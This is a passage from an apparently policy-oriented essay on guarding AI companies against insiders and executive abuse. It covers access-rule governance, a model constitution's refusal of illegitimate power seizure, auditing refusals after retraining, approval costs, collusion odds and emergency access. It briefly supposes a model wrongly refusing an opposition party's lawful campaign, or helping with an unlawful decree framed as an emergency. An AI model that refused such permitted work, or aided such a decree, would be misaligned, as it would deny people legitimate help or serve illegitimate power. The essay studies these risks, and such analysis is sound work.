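Some other companies have signed the EU's code of practice, which requires them to protect their models against insiders, but a company can do that by vetting its engineers without restraining its executives. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' public documents describe the systems that enforce access rules but not who writes the rules. The companies may have settled this privately, but until they publish the answer, outsiders can't tell whether a chief executive could exempt himself by editing a rule.

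### Rules inside the model

A company can also train a model to refuse certain requests from the company's own leaders. Anthropic's 2026 constitution forbids Claude from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks it to. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped such attempts in the past. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, the power remains subject to checks, and the people involved are acting openly.

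Whoever controls Claude's training can remove its rule against power seizure. The constitution also tells Claude not to resist correction or retraining through deception or sabotage, even if it disagrees. Anthropic has a good reason for this, because a model with mistaken values might otherwise prevent anyone from fixing them. But it means Claude can't protect the rule and can only object or decline to take part. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, so the company may also have specialised models to which the rule doesn't fully apply.

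The rule still makes abuse harder when the other controls work. The chief executive in the example would first have to have the model retrained to stop refusing, in a training job that other people can see. If AI agents did most of the company's engineering and refused to help him, he would have to find willing human engineers. Forethought recommends training AI systems that do research to refuse requests to bypass security or plant secret loyalties. Auditors would need to test for those refusals after every round of training, because the model can change even if its published constitution doesn't.

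Legitimacy can also be hard to judge. A model might refuse to help an opposition party with a lawful campaign, or help a president with an unlawful decree because the request called it an emergency measure. The constitution's absolute prohibitions therefore cover only flagrant cases, and Claude has to weigh the rest. But a leader could take power through many small steps, none of them flagrant.

### Cost, collusion and emergencies

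Controls on insiders take up staff time. If a company handled 200 requests a day and each needed ten minutes from each of two approvers, the reviews would take about 67 hours a day, or more than eight full-time jobs. The approvers would also soon stop reading carefully. Requiring two approvals only for the five most sensitive requests each week would take less than two hours a week.

The burden of security rises steeply at RAND's two highest levels, especially for protecting training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that protecting what people know and say interferes with daily work more than guarding a single file does. But logging activity on the chief executive's account would interfere with almost nobody's work, so a company that finds it too burdensome should have to explain why.

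Collusion is harder to prevent than a lone insider's misconduct, and adding approvers doesn't always help. Suppose each of two approvers has an independent 10% chance of agreeing to a bad request, and there is also a 5% chance that their boss can pressure everyone under him into agreeing. Both will agree about 6% of the time. Adding a third approver under the same boss lowers this only to about 5%. Keeping two approvers but replacing one with somebody the boss can't pressure lowers it to about 1.5%.

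In an emergency, such as a thief copying the weights, the engineer on duty should be able to cut off access without approval, because waiting can be dangerous. Giving someone more access should still take two people. Carlucci and colleagues found something close to the opposite in published policies, which name somebody who may temporarily widen a model's use before an audit but nobody with the matching power to narrow it.

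An executive could also abuse the power to cut off access by declaring an emergency and locking out the evaluators. Emergency restrictions should therefore expire after a day unless two people renew them, and they should never stop the log or prevent its codes from reaching outside parties.

Sometimes a company will need to widen access quickly, for example to analyse an attack with a model that doesn't refuse questions about hacking. It can prepare by having more approvers than it needs. If five independent approvers each have a 70% chance of answering the phone at night, the chance that at least one will answer is 99.8%.
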